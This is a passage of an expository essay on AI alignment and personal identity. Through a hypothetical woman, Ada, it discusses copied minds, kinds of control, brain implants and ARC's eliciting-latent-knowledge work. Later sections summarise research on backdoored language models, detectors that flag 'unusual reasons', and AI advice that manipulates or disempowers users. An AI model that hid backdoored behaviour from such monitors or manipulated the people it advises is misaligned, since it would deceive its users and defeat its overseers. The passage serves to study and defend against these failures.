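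Language models already raise this question, so recent work on AI systems offers more ways to count minds. One model holds many conversations at once, on machines in different data centres. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin ask which of those processes would belong to the same mind, if there are minds there at all. They leave open the possibility that one system hosts several minds of several kinds. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), two systems could share one functional self and still be separate candidates for welfare. On this view, the copies could all be Ada in character, but each could suffer separately. I think this is the most useful of these proposals, because it would explain why a comfortable Ada in one building doesn't make up for a miserable one in another.

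*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting computations, because systems that people can clone or fork are hard to count as individuals. But then one Ada running a thousand times faster than normal would count as much as a thousand Adas at normal speed. If the town allocated votes by computation, she would win the vote on the railway station without any copying.

A reporter could say how many copies are running, when they separated and what each remembers, but it couldn't say how many people that makes until somebody had chosen a way to count. The delegation chain doesn't provide a way to count either. Ada can name one copy as her delegate, but then the other 999 have no say in whether the AI keeps them running. Asking all the Adas might seem fairer, but someone would first have to decide how many votes they had. Their answer could also differ from the one Ada gave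 before the copying, when she might have said that one survivor is enough, because each of the 999 now facing deletion could vote against deletion.

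## In control: enhancement, brain implants and advice from machines

Even if there is only one Ada and everyone agrees that she is alive, an AI instructed to keep her in control may be unable to determine whether it has succeeded. "In control" has at least four meanings, and a person can lose control in one sense while keeping it in the others.

Suppose Ada moves to the coast. She has *authority* over the move if the lease needs her signature. She has *influence* over it if she would have stayed at home had she wanted to. She *endorses* it if she still approves when she thinks it over. Her wish to move is *unmanipulated* if nobody tricked, drugged or conditioned her into having it.

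In ordinary life the four kinds of control usually go together. Most adults sign their own leases, removal firms deliver where the customer tells them to, and people often regret what a pushy salesman talked them into. So people rarely have to say which kind of control they mean, much as doctors once didn't have to choose between heartbeat and brain function when deciding whether a patient was alive.

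### Losing one kind of control at a time

After Ada has a stroke, a court appoints a guardian who signs every document but always does what Ada asks, so Ada loses only her authority.

Her car is supposed to take whichever route she picks, but a fault makes it always take the coast road. She happens to pick the coast road, and would still pick it however long she thought about it. She has no influence over the route, though she won't notice until she picks a different one.

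Ada also keeps putting off a letter to her brother. She could write it any evening, and nobody has talked her out of it, but she is ashamed whenever she thinks about it. Here she lacks endorsement. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will around this idea, in which a person acts of her own free will when she is moved by a desire she wants to be moved by.

Finally, a property developer slips Ada a drug that makes her long for the sea. She signs the lease. She could have refused, and she approves of her choice whenever she reflects on it, but she has the wish only because of the developer. Frankfurt thought where a desire came from made no difference, but others disagree. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which brainwashing makes a good person do something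 bad. The victim acts on her own beliefs and desires, yet few people would hold her responsible. Richter replies that she lacks only moral autonomy and still has some autonomy of another kind, since she chooses her means and sets her priorities. This may be true, but the AI would still need to know which kind of autonomy Ada's instructions were about.

### An upgrade that changes what Ada wants

Ada has always planned to spend her old age near her brother, growing vegetables. At sixty she has an operation that improves her memory and reasoning. A year later gardening bores her, and she wants to do mathematics in a city where she would see her brother only twice a year. She knows exactly what the surgeons did, and she is glad they did it.

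Ada still has authority, and the AI does what she asks. But her influence now depends on which of her wishes count. Those she has had for a year determine where she lives, while those she had for decades determine nothing. She also endorses the move now, although she would have hated the idea before. (Whether the woman with the upgrade is still the same person is a separate question, and the difficulty remains even if she is.)

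People change like this without surgery. A girl who learns to read may come to want a life her parents can't picture, and few would say school took control away from her. The upgrade resembles education if it changed Ada's mind by giving her reasons. Perhaps she now remembers how restless she was every summer in the garden, and the old Ada would have changed her mind too if she had reread her diaries. It is less like education if the surgeons also altered the circuits that make some activities rewarding, because then no reasoning led from the old wish to the new one.

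A rough test is whether the old Ada would have changed her mind if she had seen the same facts and had enough time. The test is least useful for large upgrades, because the old Ada might not have been able to follow the reasoning that persuaded the new one.

Ada's approval afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the clinic offers three upgrades, which would turn her into a mathematician, a hermit or a politician. Whichever she chose, she would be glad of it and would hate to have had either of the others. The AI's prediction of whether she will approve doesn't help her choose, because it is the same for all three. She might favour one upgrade before the operation, but she would be judging with the memory and reasoning that she wants to improve.

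### Wishes that depend on a switch

Brain implants already change some patients' wishes. In *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest, which can be switched on and off from outside the body. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Stimulation reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild, and he began calling himself "Mr. B. II". About six months after the surgery, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and became devoted to Johnny Cash. He bought all of Cash's CDs and stopped playing the Rolling Stones, his favourites for decades. Whenever the stimulator's batteries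 ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old records.

Nobody has to decide which of Mr B.'s tastes is the real one, but another Dutch patient had to make a more serious choice. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, report that stimulation for Parkinson's disease had made a 62-year-old man manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and became incapable of making his own decisions. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his judgment returned, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. He had to choose between living in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, and living in a psychiatric ward, able to move but manic. The doctors asked him while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward.

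He had used his capacity to decide in order to give it up. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares this to an advance directive, in which people set out how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. But dementia takes that capacity away slowly and for good, whereas this man lost it at once and could get it back when the stimulation stopped. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors should offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If he refuses that offer while competent, they should respect his refusal.

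The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the man might have felt more authentic with the stimulation on. Richter objects that this is speculation, because she had no statement from the man to support it. Richter also considers a patient whose personality changes radically but who stays competent. He thinks removing the device against that patient's present wishes would be far too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this before the treatment.

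The doctors in the Dutch case could use a simple rule because the man was competent in only one state. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a harder case. Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation to remove it. She understands both options in either state.

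Meier and D'Sa compare five ways of handling such a conflict:

- The doctors follow the wish that Ruth has in her usual state. This works badly if the cancer treatment forces them to change her settings for good.
- They follow her latest wish, though she may have spent very little time in the state that produced it.
- They follow her earliest wish, which gives her the least time to think and conflicts with a competent patient's legal right to change her mind.
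- They record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
- They look for a treatment she would accept in both states, but there may not be one.

Recording her reasons probably reveals the most, but Ruth has to judge the recordings with the stimulator either on or off, so she never judges them from a neutral point of view. Meier and D'Sa decline to name a winner, because that would mean choosing between rival theories of the self. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) do defend a theory in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. They argue that authenticity depends on a person's values over time rather than at a single moment. This could help Ruth, who has a lifetime of earlier decisions to compare with her present wishes. It would help less with someone who had used a device for forty years, because she would have a long history of valuing things with it on.

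Suppose Ada gets an implant that lifts her mood and also makes her approve of the implant. She wants to keep it while it is on but wants it removed whenever it is off. Her approval would be some evidence in the implant's favour if she approved only because she felt better. But engineers could build a device that made her approve of it without improving her mood, and she would defend it just as warmly while miserable. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* makes the related point that someone can find stimulation rewarding and seek more of it without valuing it on reflection.

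It is hard to say how often real patients disagree with themselves in this way. When De Haan and colleagues interviewed people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some felt they had become more themselves, while others noticed changes in their behaviour that felt alien, according to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. Quantitative evidence is also scarce. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review covering ten years, included 77 papers, of which 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and the like, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

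### Advice that Ada can't check

Ada could also leave her brain unaltered and rely on a machine for advice. Suppose she consults one about her health, savings and family, and its reasoning is too complicated for her to check. In one year she brings it 200 decisions. In 40 of them she first leans the other way, but she changes her mind each time. She keeps her authority, because the machine would obey her if she refused its advice. In one sense she also keeps her influence, since a different final wish would lead to a different outcome. But her final wish always matches the machine's recommendation, and in those 40 cases her first opinion has no effect.

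This is not necessarily bad for her. If the advice is good, she may be getting what she would have chosen had she understood everything. Patients rely on doctors in a similar way, but they can ask for a second opinion, and doctors must follow professional rules. Ada has no comparable protection unless someone can judge the machine's advice independently.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often conversations with an AI could undermine people's control over their lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked when the study came out. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.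 Taking advice doesn't count in itself, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS.

A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. It rated a conversation severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user systematically left moral judgments to it.

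Of the three kinds of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The team also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of users acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

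The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had come to believe something false. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a user is in control, for much the same reason that Ada's approval is weak evidence for her implant. This could matter for training, because developers use people's preferences to shape their models. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of such preferences to select among Claude's answers to artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

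These figures come from one company's consumer product in one week, and other assistants may do better or worse. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which leaves room for many small errors. The team examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted following the advice but never came back to say so. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low for this reason. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

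### Keeping the vote and losing influence

People can also lose influence together, without anyone giving or taking bad advice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI seizing power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

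If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will tend to lose to those that don't. Wages then fall, and people have less power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion in their favour, so people who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep in another. Ada could still own her house and vote in every election, but her vote would have less effect on what the government did.

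Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people start with all the income in an economy, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they become twice as rich but receive only 2% of the total. Many of them might not feel they had lost anything, at least until they had to compete with the recipients of the other 98% for something like land or energy.

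*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs a defence, because AI companies currently rely on human customers, stable governments and a great deal of human labour, and this loss of power might damage all three before machines could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection by expecting that AI systems might eventually do business mostly for their own purposes. But that describes a late stage and doesn't show that progress would continue long enough to reach it.

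It is also unclear how much influence people would lose once institutions stopped needing their work. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. This shows that formal authority can protect people who have little economic power. However, pensioners' countries still depend on other people's work, so the example doesn't show how a government would behave if it didn't need anyone to work.

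### Missing facts and changed preferences

The table shows which kinds of control Ada has after the upgrade, with the implant switched on, and when she always follows advice she can't check.

| Kind of control | Upgrade | Implant on | Unchecked advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence | Yes, for her new wishes | Yes, for the wishes she has with it on | Only if she refuses the advice, which she never does |
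| Endorsement | Afterwards, but not before | Only while it is on | Yes |
| Unmanipulated wishes | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |

When Ada takes the machine's advice, she may be missing a fact. Perhaps the machine's makers earn a commission on the investments it recommends, and it has spent years making her less cautious with money. If she found out, she might stop trusting it, and most people would agree that she had not been in control. ARC says that narrow questions can't detect subtle manipulation, because a narrow reporter may treat a clever plan that the questioner can't understand as if it were chance.

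Ada knows what the surgeons did in the upgrade, how her wishes changed and what she would have thought of the change beforehand. Even if a perfectly honest reporter confirmed all of this, people could still disagree about whether she is in control. Someone who cares about authority would say that she is, while someone who thinks she should have endorsed her new wishes before getting them would say that she isn't. People could disagree about the implant in the same way if Ada asked for it knowing that it would make her approve of it.

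The delegation chain favours one side of this disagreement. Each Ada chooses the next, and the last one judges what the AI should do, much like following a patient's latest wish. That rule is natural when people change by living and learning. But if Ada has the upgrade along the way, her new wishes guide everything the AI does from then on. The earlier Ada, who wanted to grow old near her brother, can choose whether to have the operation but has no say after that.

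## The same thing: unfamiliar physics and unusual origins

So far Ada has changed while the AI's picture of the world stayed the same. But the AI may discover that its picture was wrong. Suppose its designers told it to keep her room warm, and it later learns to model the room as a collection of quantum fields, with nothing labelled "warmth" or even "room".

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's goal is defined in terms of the things in its old model, and may have no definite meaning in the new one. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which a new model doesn't change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings only stand in for what the designer wants, and the agent may learn to manipulate them, which is the same problem the SmartVault's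 owner had with her camera.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc's method starts from a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of the old model is. He looks for a translation, φ, that matches each state of the new model to states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. A new state's value is then the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities.

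To find φ, de Blanc also needs a translation in the other direction. With a good pair of translations, the agent can translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, translate the prediction back and get roughly the right answer. The same should hold starting from the old model, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair with the smallest total.

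A very small case shows what this does. A robot without sensors moves along a corridor that it models as two squares. It can step left or right, and if it steps into a wall it stays where it is. Its goal gives the right square a value of 1 and the left square 0. Then it learns that the corridor has three squares. De Blanc's criterion gives this translation:

| New square | Counts as old left | Counts as old right | New value |
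|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total mismatch is 4.59 when the middle square counts half as each old square, and 4.68 when it counts entirely as one of them, so the method gives the even split. But the designers never said that getting halfway was half as good. If they wanted the robot to reach a charger on the right-hand wall, the middle square is worth nothing. If they wanted to keep it away from a leak on the left, the middle may be as good as the right. The value of 0.5 reflects how the squares are connected, not why the designers wanted the robot on the right.

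In De Blanc's own test, an agent was in a corridor that turned out to have five squares instead of four, and it could see when it was at either end. His program found several solutions, depending on where its search began. The best of ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle square 0.503 to 0.496 between the two old inner squares. The goal was to stand at the right-hand end, so the split did no harm. If the goal had been the square just before that end, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the target. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model.

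The method also ignores labels and compares only how states behave. Suppose the AI's old model has one entry for Ada, and a better model has separate entries for her and a duplicate who acts exactly as she would. The method would tend to match both new entries to the old one, although her brother may care about exactly the difference between them.

### Finding what plays the old role

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes, as a simpler default, that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should value that other thing in the same way. For example, physicists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. For someone who loved warm summers, it makes more sense to say that warmth is this motion and go on loving summer than to conclude that warmth never existed.

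Some values are harder to rescue. A person who had always valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chili peppers would learn that the two are physically different, and might have to decide again how much she liked each. Another person might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. Arbital suggests that she go back to her original liking for warmth instead of looking for whatever in physics most resembles the fluid. It also concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent, so the argument rests on what people find sensible before they have a theory.

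Finding the new thing that plays an old concept's role can also force a decision about cases the old concept didn't cover. *Ontology identification* imagines an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The AI's first model treats carbon atoms as basic. When it learns about nuclear physics, the obvious fix is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the original goal didn't specify whether that mattered. The essay compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how much to value a mind that has only some of them. The AI could ask its programmers, but it may not be able to identify them if its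 instructions describe programmers as made of basic carbon atoms.

Better physics doesn't by itself make it unclear whether Ada is alive. She was always made of quantum fields, and whatever made "she is alive" true before their discovery still does. The difficulty comes when engineers build something that plays only part of the original's role. An upload has her memories and character but not her body, so the rule that the new thing inherits the old thing's value doesn't determine how much of that value the upload should inherit.

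### Food and shelter in a virtual world

Ada's surroundings can raise the same difficulty. Suppose she lives in a virtual flat, where she eats bread, sleeps in a bed and locks the door at night. The AI has to decide whether she is fed, housed and safe.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. On this view, Ada's bed exists, although it is made of data instead of wood, and she isn't under an illusion when she sees it. He also thinks life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one.

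Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, grants for the sake of argument that nobody inside a simulation could tell it from the real world, but says the two would still differ. Someone has to build and program a virtual world, so it is younger than the real one, and it will end when its machines fail. He also argues that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram and not a kind of tiger. His most practical point is that a body still has to eat and excrete while its senses are being deceived. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that designers of virtual things always copy their originals selectively. A virtual kitchen might have a working tap but no pipes behind the wall.

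If Ada is lying in bed with a headset on, Champagne is clearly right about food. Virtual bread won't feed her, and Chalmers can agree, because a loaf can be a real digital object without being nourishing. If Ada is an upload, she has no stomach. Virtual bread might stop her simulated hunger, but electricity keeps her running. Locking her virtual door keeps out virtual burglars but doesn't stop a technician from switching off the server, and a fire in her virtual kitchen may not harm her.

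So "fed" could mean that she isn't hungry or that she has what she needs to keep going, and she can now have one without the other. A reporter could answer both questions, and someone responsible for Ada would want both answers. It is harder to say whether she has a home. *ELK Thought Dump* contrasts two views that bear on this. A physicalist who discovered that people live in a simulation would face serious questions about what reality is. A computationalist, who thinks reality is what is computed, would mainly want to know whether anyone could get out or influence what happens.

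### Asking how a thing came about

Champagne compares his argument from history to the work of art curators, who check for forgeries by examining a painting closely and tracing its ownership back to the artist. ARC similarly relies on history to avoid questions about what counts as the same thing. The AI has to say whether an object came about in the way people assume, without having to say whether it is the same chair or a real strawberry.

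Suppose the AI models a room as constantly changing fields, and Ada asks whether her chair is the one she sat in a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no lasting object called a chair. Ada uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same now as it did then, and her explanation is correct. If somebody had swapped it for a matching chair during that minute, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, it would be wrong to tell her that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. People might argue about whether the chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair, but they would agree that something happened to it.

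If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. Ada can ask instead whether it came from a strawberry plant. If the AI also made the plant, she can go further back and ask whether the plant grew from a seed, and whether that seed came from another plant. For the assembled strawberry, the answers lead back only to the AI, while for an ordinary strawberry they lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that this was a strawberry plant.

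Sometimes the assumed history is mistaken. ARC imagines people who think that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus made them ill, the AI should say that miasma was present, because viruses cause the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a terrorist poisoned them, it should not, because the poison only coincidentally produced the same pattern. Arbital recommends this kind of rescue, but here it is shaky. Someone who believed in miasma might ask whether opening a window would clear it, and neither yes nor no would be a good translation of what the AI knows about viruses. ARC accepts that the idea of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous answers, and wouldn't count a failure here against a training method.

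The test lets a reporter leave out a lot about the tiny machines in Bob's brain. The reporter has to reveal the ones behind "Paris" but not the ones behind his random choice of 7, and ARC doesn't expect it to mention machines that could make his neurons fire but are currently doing very little. The test compares what happened with the account a person would give, and most people have no account of what individual neurons do.

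This leaves room for manipulation. In one of ARC's examples, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, through steps that each look ordinary to the viewer, to devote his life to making paperclips five years later. ARC tentatively suggests comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the viewer beforehand. If he values paperclips only in the one where he saw that advert, the AI should discount his conclusion there. But if people slowly went mad in most possible atmospheres, this comparison could wrongly discount the conclusions of the sane people who breathed normal air. ARC therefore wants the AI to prefer conditions close to those that people are adapted to. An uploaded mind in a virtual flat lives in very different conditions.

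### Murdered and replaced, or scanned with consent

Suppose the forecast shows Ada's upload chatting happily to her brother tomorrow evening. The test gives a clear result, because the woman he talked to this morning had a living brain, and she didn't simply live through the day. But at least two unusual histories could lead to this conversation. Somebody might have killed her at noon and started an upload from a secret scan. Or she might have gone to a clinic, signed a consent form and had her brain scanned and destroyed.

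| Question | Ordinary day | Murdered and replaced | Scanned with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she live through the day in the usual way? | Yes | No | No |
| Did she know about the scan beforehand? | There was none | No | Yes |
| Did she agree to it? | There was none | No | Yes |
| Is the person talking to her brother Ada? | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Since ARC asks only that a reporter not pass off an unusual history as the ordinary one, a reporter that met this minimum might not tell the murder from the visit to the clinic. A person would have to ask the further questions. These should be easy to answer, since they are about forms, conversations and what Ada knew, and nobody needs to understand how the scanner works. (Whether people should reject the second history merely because it is unusual is a separate question.)

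The answers show who wronged Ada, but not whether she died. If she survives wherever her mind continues, then even the murdered Ada survived, provided the secret scan was up to date. The killer destroyed her body and forced a new existence on her, which is a terrible crime but perhaps not murder. If she is a living body, the Ada who signed the form is dead, and the clinic killed her with her permission. The two histories differ in whether Ada consented, but in both, whether she died depends on which theory of identity is right.

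Her consent isn't completely clear either, because it may have depended on how the clinic described the procedure. If the clinic told her that she would wake up in a computer, and that was false, she agreed to her own death by mistake, and nobody could have corrected her without first settling what a person is. A reporter, or anyone else, could probably find out only what the clinic told her and whether she would have signed a blunter form.

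The test also depends on which story people take to be ordinary. If half the town had already uploaded, her brother might assume that she had too, and his story about the happy conversation would then be true. A reporter that looked only for departures from the questioner's beliefs would find none.

### Teaching a machine to notice abnormal causes

To use the test, an AI would have to notice when a familiar-looking result has an unfamiliar cause. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* attempts part of this without translating the AI's internal model into human terms. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". The detector first learns what goes on inside the model in cases that people trust, then flags cases where the model reaches an answer in a different way. If a predictor has always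 forecast that Ada will look well because she will eat and sleep, a forecast that relies on a doctored camera should involve different internal processes.

Researchers test the idea on models they have deliberately given two ways of answering. In one set of tests, the model answers correctly when "Alice" appears in the question and follows a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. Researchers train the detector only on the model's answers to the Alice questions, then test whether it flags answers to the Bob questions as abnormal. The usual score, called AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random abnormal case as stranger than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *MAD research update*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reported an average of 0.95. But every normal question contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the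 name was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter with names not used in training. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the average score across detectors was 0.93 for addition but only 0.53 for judging a text's sentiment, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked for every model and task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* had found that detection was worse when the model's internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together.

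The most recent method does much better on its own tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) changes a network's parameters slightly, up to a thousand times for a language model, and records how well each changed version predicts the original output. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two inputs, the same changes should improve or worsen its predictions for both. An input is suspect if its prediction quality doesn't vary in step with that of trusted inputs.

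The researchers tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In one test, a small model called Gemma 2 2B insulted the user if a short biography implied they were a software engineer, and otherwise answered helpfully. The new method scored 0.982, while the best older detector scored 0.761. When the researchers trained the model to make its internal states look normal during the misbehaviour, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but only on arithmetic, and with test questions no harder than the trusted ones.

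That last limit matters for Ada because a detector could learn from thousands of her ordinary days but would have to judge days in circumstances she had never been in. This is closer to the harder test that many of Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed. The new method also responds to mere novelty. A network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles processed photographs of house numbers differently enough for the method to set them apart, although nobody had tampered with the photographs. Ada's first week on a boat might look abnormal for the same reason.

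Keenan and colleagues also gave one model two backdoors, and the method sorted their outputs into separate groups. A murder and a visit to a clinic might likewise leave different traces in a predictor, but the groups would be unlabeled, so a person would still have to work out which was which. The method takes about 12 seconds per input on the small model, compared with a tenth of a second for older detectors. It also needs examples in which people trust both the model's answers and its internal workings. In one image test, its score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor.

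For Ada, the trusted examples would come from the years when she had a living brain. If she then spent 27 uneventful years as an upload, a detector trained only on the earlier years might flag every one of those nearly ten thousand days.

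## Avoiding unclear futures: the argument and its premises

A detector that flags every day of Ada's life as an upload may not be making a mistake. If nobody can say whether the upload is Ada, the AI could simply choose a plan that never leads to an upload. ARC relies on this idea when it argues that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

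1. For now, it is enough that people stay alive, safe and able to decide harder questions later.
2. Some futures that the AI can bring about clearly meet this condition.
3. The AI may treat an unclear future as a failure.
4. The AI never answers "yes" in an unclear case.
5. Staying within clear futures doesn't cost people too much.

If all five premises are true, an AI can look after Ada without anyone settling what "alive" or "the same person" means in a transformed future. Premise 4 depends on whether an AI can recognise an unclear case, and premise 5 depends on what happens to people who want to be transformed. Premises 1 to 3 describe what the AI should aim for, and they could be wrong even if it recognised every unclear case.

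### Questions that can wait

Premise 1 lets people leave hard questions to later members of the delegation chain. ARC's example is whether an alien form of life matters morally. Those members can work on the question over many generations, using whatever tools and AI systems they have built by then. If they can't answer it, ARC sees little hope that anyone could.

Waiting is harder in this plan because the AI has to gather resources while people think. Suppose it could mine a moon where crystals grow, spread and repair themselves. Ada's successors might need two hundred years to decide whether the crystals matter, but mining would destroy the crystals in one year. The AI can leave that moon alone, and it loses little by doing so if there are plenty of others. But if a rival AI takes every moon that Ada's AI leaves, her successors may have very little influence by the time they reach wise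 opinions.

ARC is aware of this. It says its AI needs to look to the far future only when competing with unaligned AI, and it wants people who grow slowly and carefully to remain competitive. Premise 1 is most plausible when there is no such race, or when these people can keep up.

### Different ways of learning the same facts

Premise 1 also assumes that people who knew the facts would agree about who is safe. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, Charlie Steiner, the commenter who was uneasy about the diamond, denied that there is a single state of knowing all the facts. He argued that people can learn the same facts in different ways and reach different judgments "in even mildly interesting cases". He compared looking for the one correct judgment to telling someone to use "the true model of the axioms". A set of axioms can describe many different mathematical structures,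 and the axioms don't determine which is the true one. Ada's case raises the same problem, because the clinic could describe one procedure as either a transfer to a computer or the destruction of her brain.

One possible fix is to present the facts in many ways and average the judgments. Steiner thinks this would work when people settle on a few sensible answers. In other cases, people care about how they reach a judgment and would call a simple average biased. For example, a juror might not want her verdict averaged with the one she would have given after seeing a gruesome photograph. Sometimes people's answers differ so widely that the AI should conclude they can't judge the question well and give their opinions little weight.

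Christiano replied that the AI only has to avoid unambiguously bad answers. If some way of revealing the facts would lead a person to agree with the AI, and she could defend her view, the answer is probably acceptable. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic. ARC's informal criteria for a convincing failure similarly require the AI's answer to differ from the better one by a lot, compared with any looseness in the question. If Ada's house is 20 metres from the sea at high tide and 30 at low tide, "25 metres" is not a failure but "three kilometres" is.

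This request sounded to Steiner like asking for a case where people would sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and he thinks such cases exist. People who come across them by accident may do little harm, but an AI that searches for plans people approve of could be pushed towards plans they can't judge reliably. Suppose sensible people would approve of one disastrous plan in a thousand if it were presented in the right way. Someone who considers ten disastrous plans has about a 1% chance of coming across one they would approve of, while a search through a million disastrous plans would find roughly a thousand.

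Another commenter agreed that the problem is real but thought ARC was only postponing it, because many failures of a reporter don't depend on how people learn the facts. Postponing it is a reasonable way to organise research, but the argument for avoidance needs a stricter standard than Christiano's. Once Ada's upload is running, "Ada is alive" is a defensible answer, since someone who knew all the facts could agree with it if they believed that people survive wherever their minds continue. A reporter that said "yes" would not be giving an unambiguously bad answer. But an AI looking for futures with a "yes" would count uploading Ada as a success, and could upload everyone else too. So a reporter could meet ARC's definition of success and still violate premise 4.

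### Steering without classifying everything

Premise 2 is that the AI can reach some futures where people are clearly alive, safe and able to decide. Its best defence comes from a discussion about whether a reporter would have to extend human concepts without limit.

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, examines what would follow if someone solved the problem. It assumes a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake, and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't label themselves. Developers could add its new answers to the training data for another reporter, and repeat this until they had one that answered every case. That seems too good to be true, because extending "diamond" to a very unfamiliar case depends on what people want from diamonds, and the original data contained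 only answers to factual questions.

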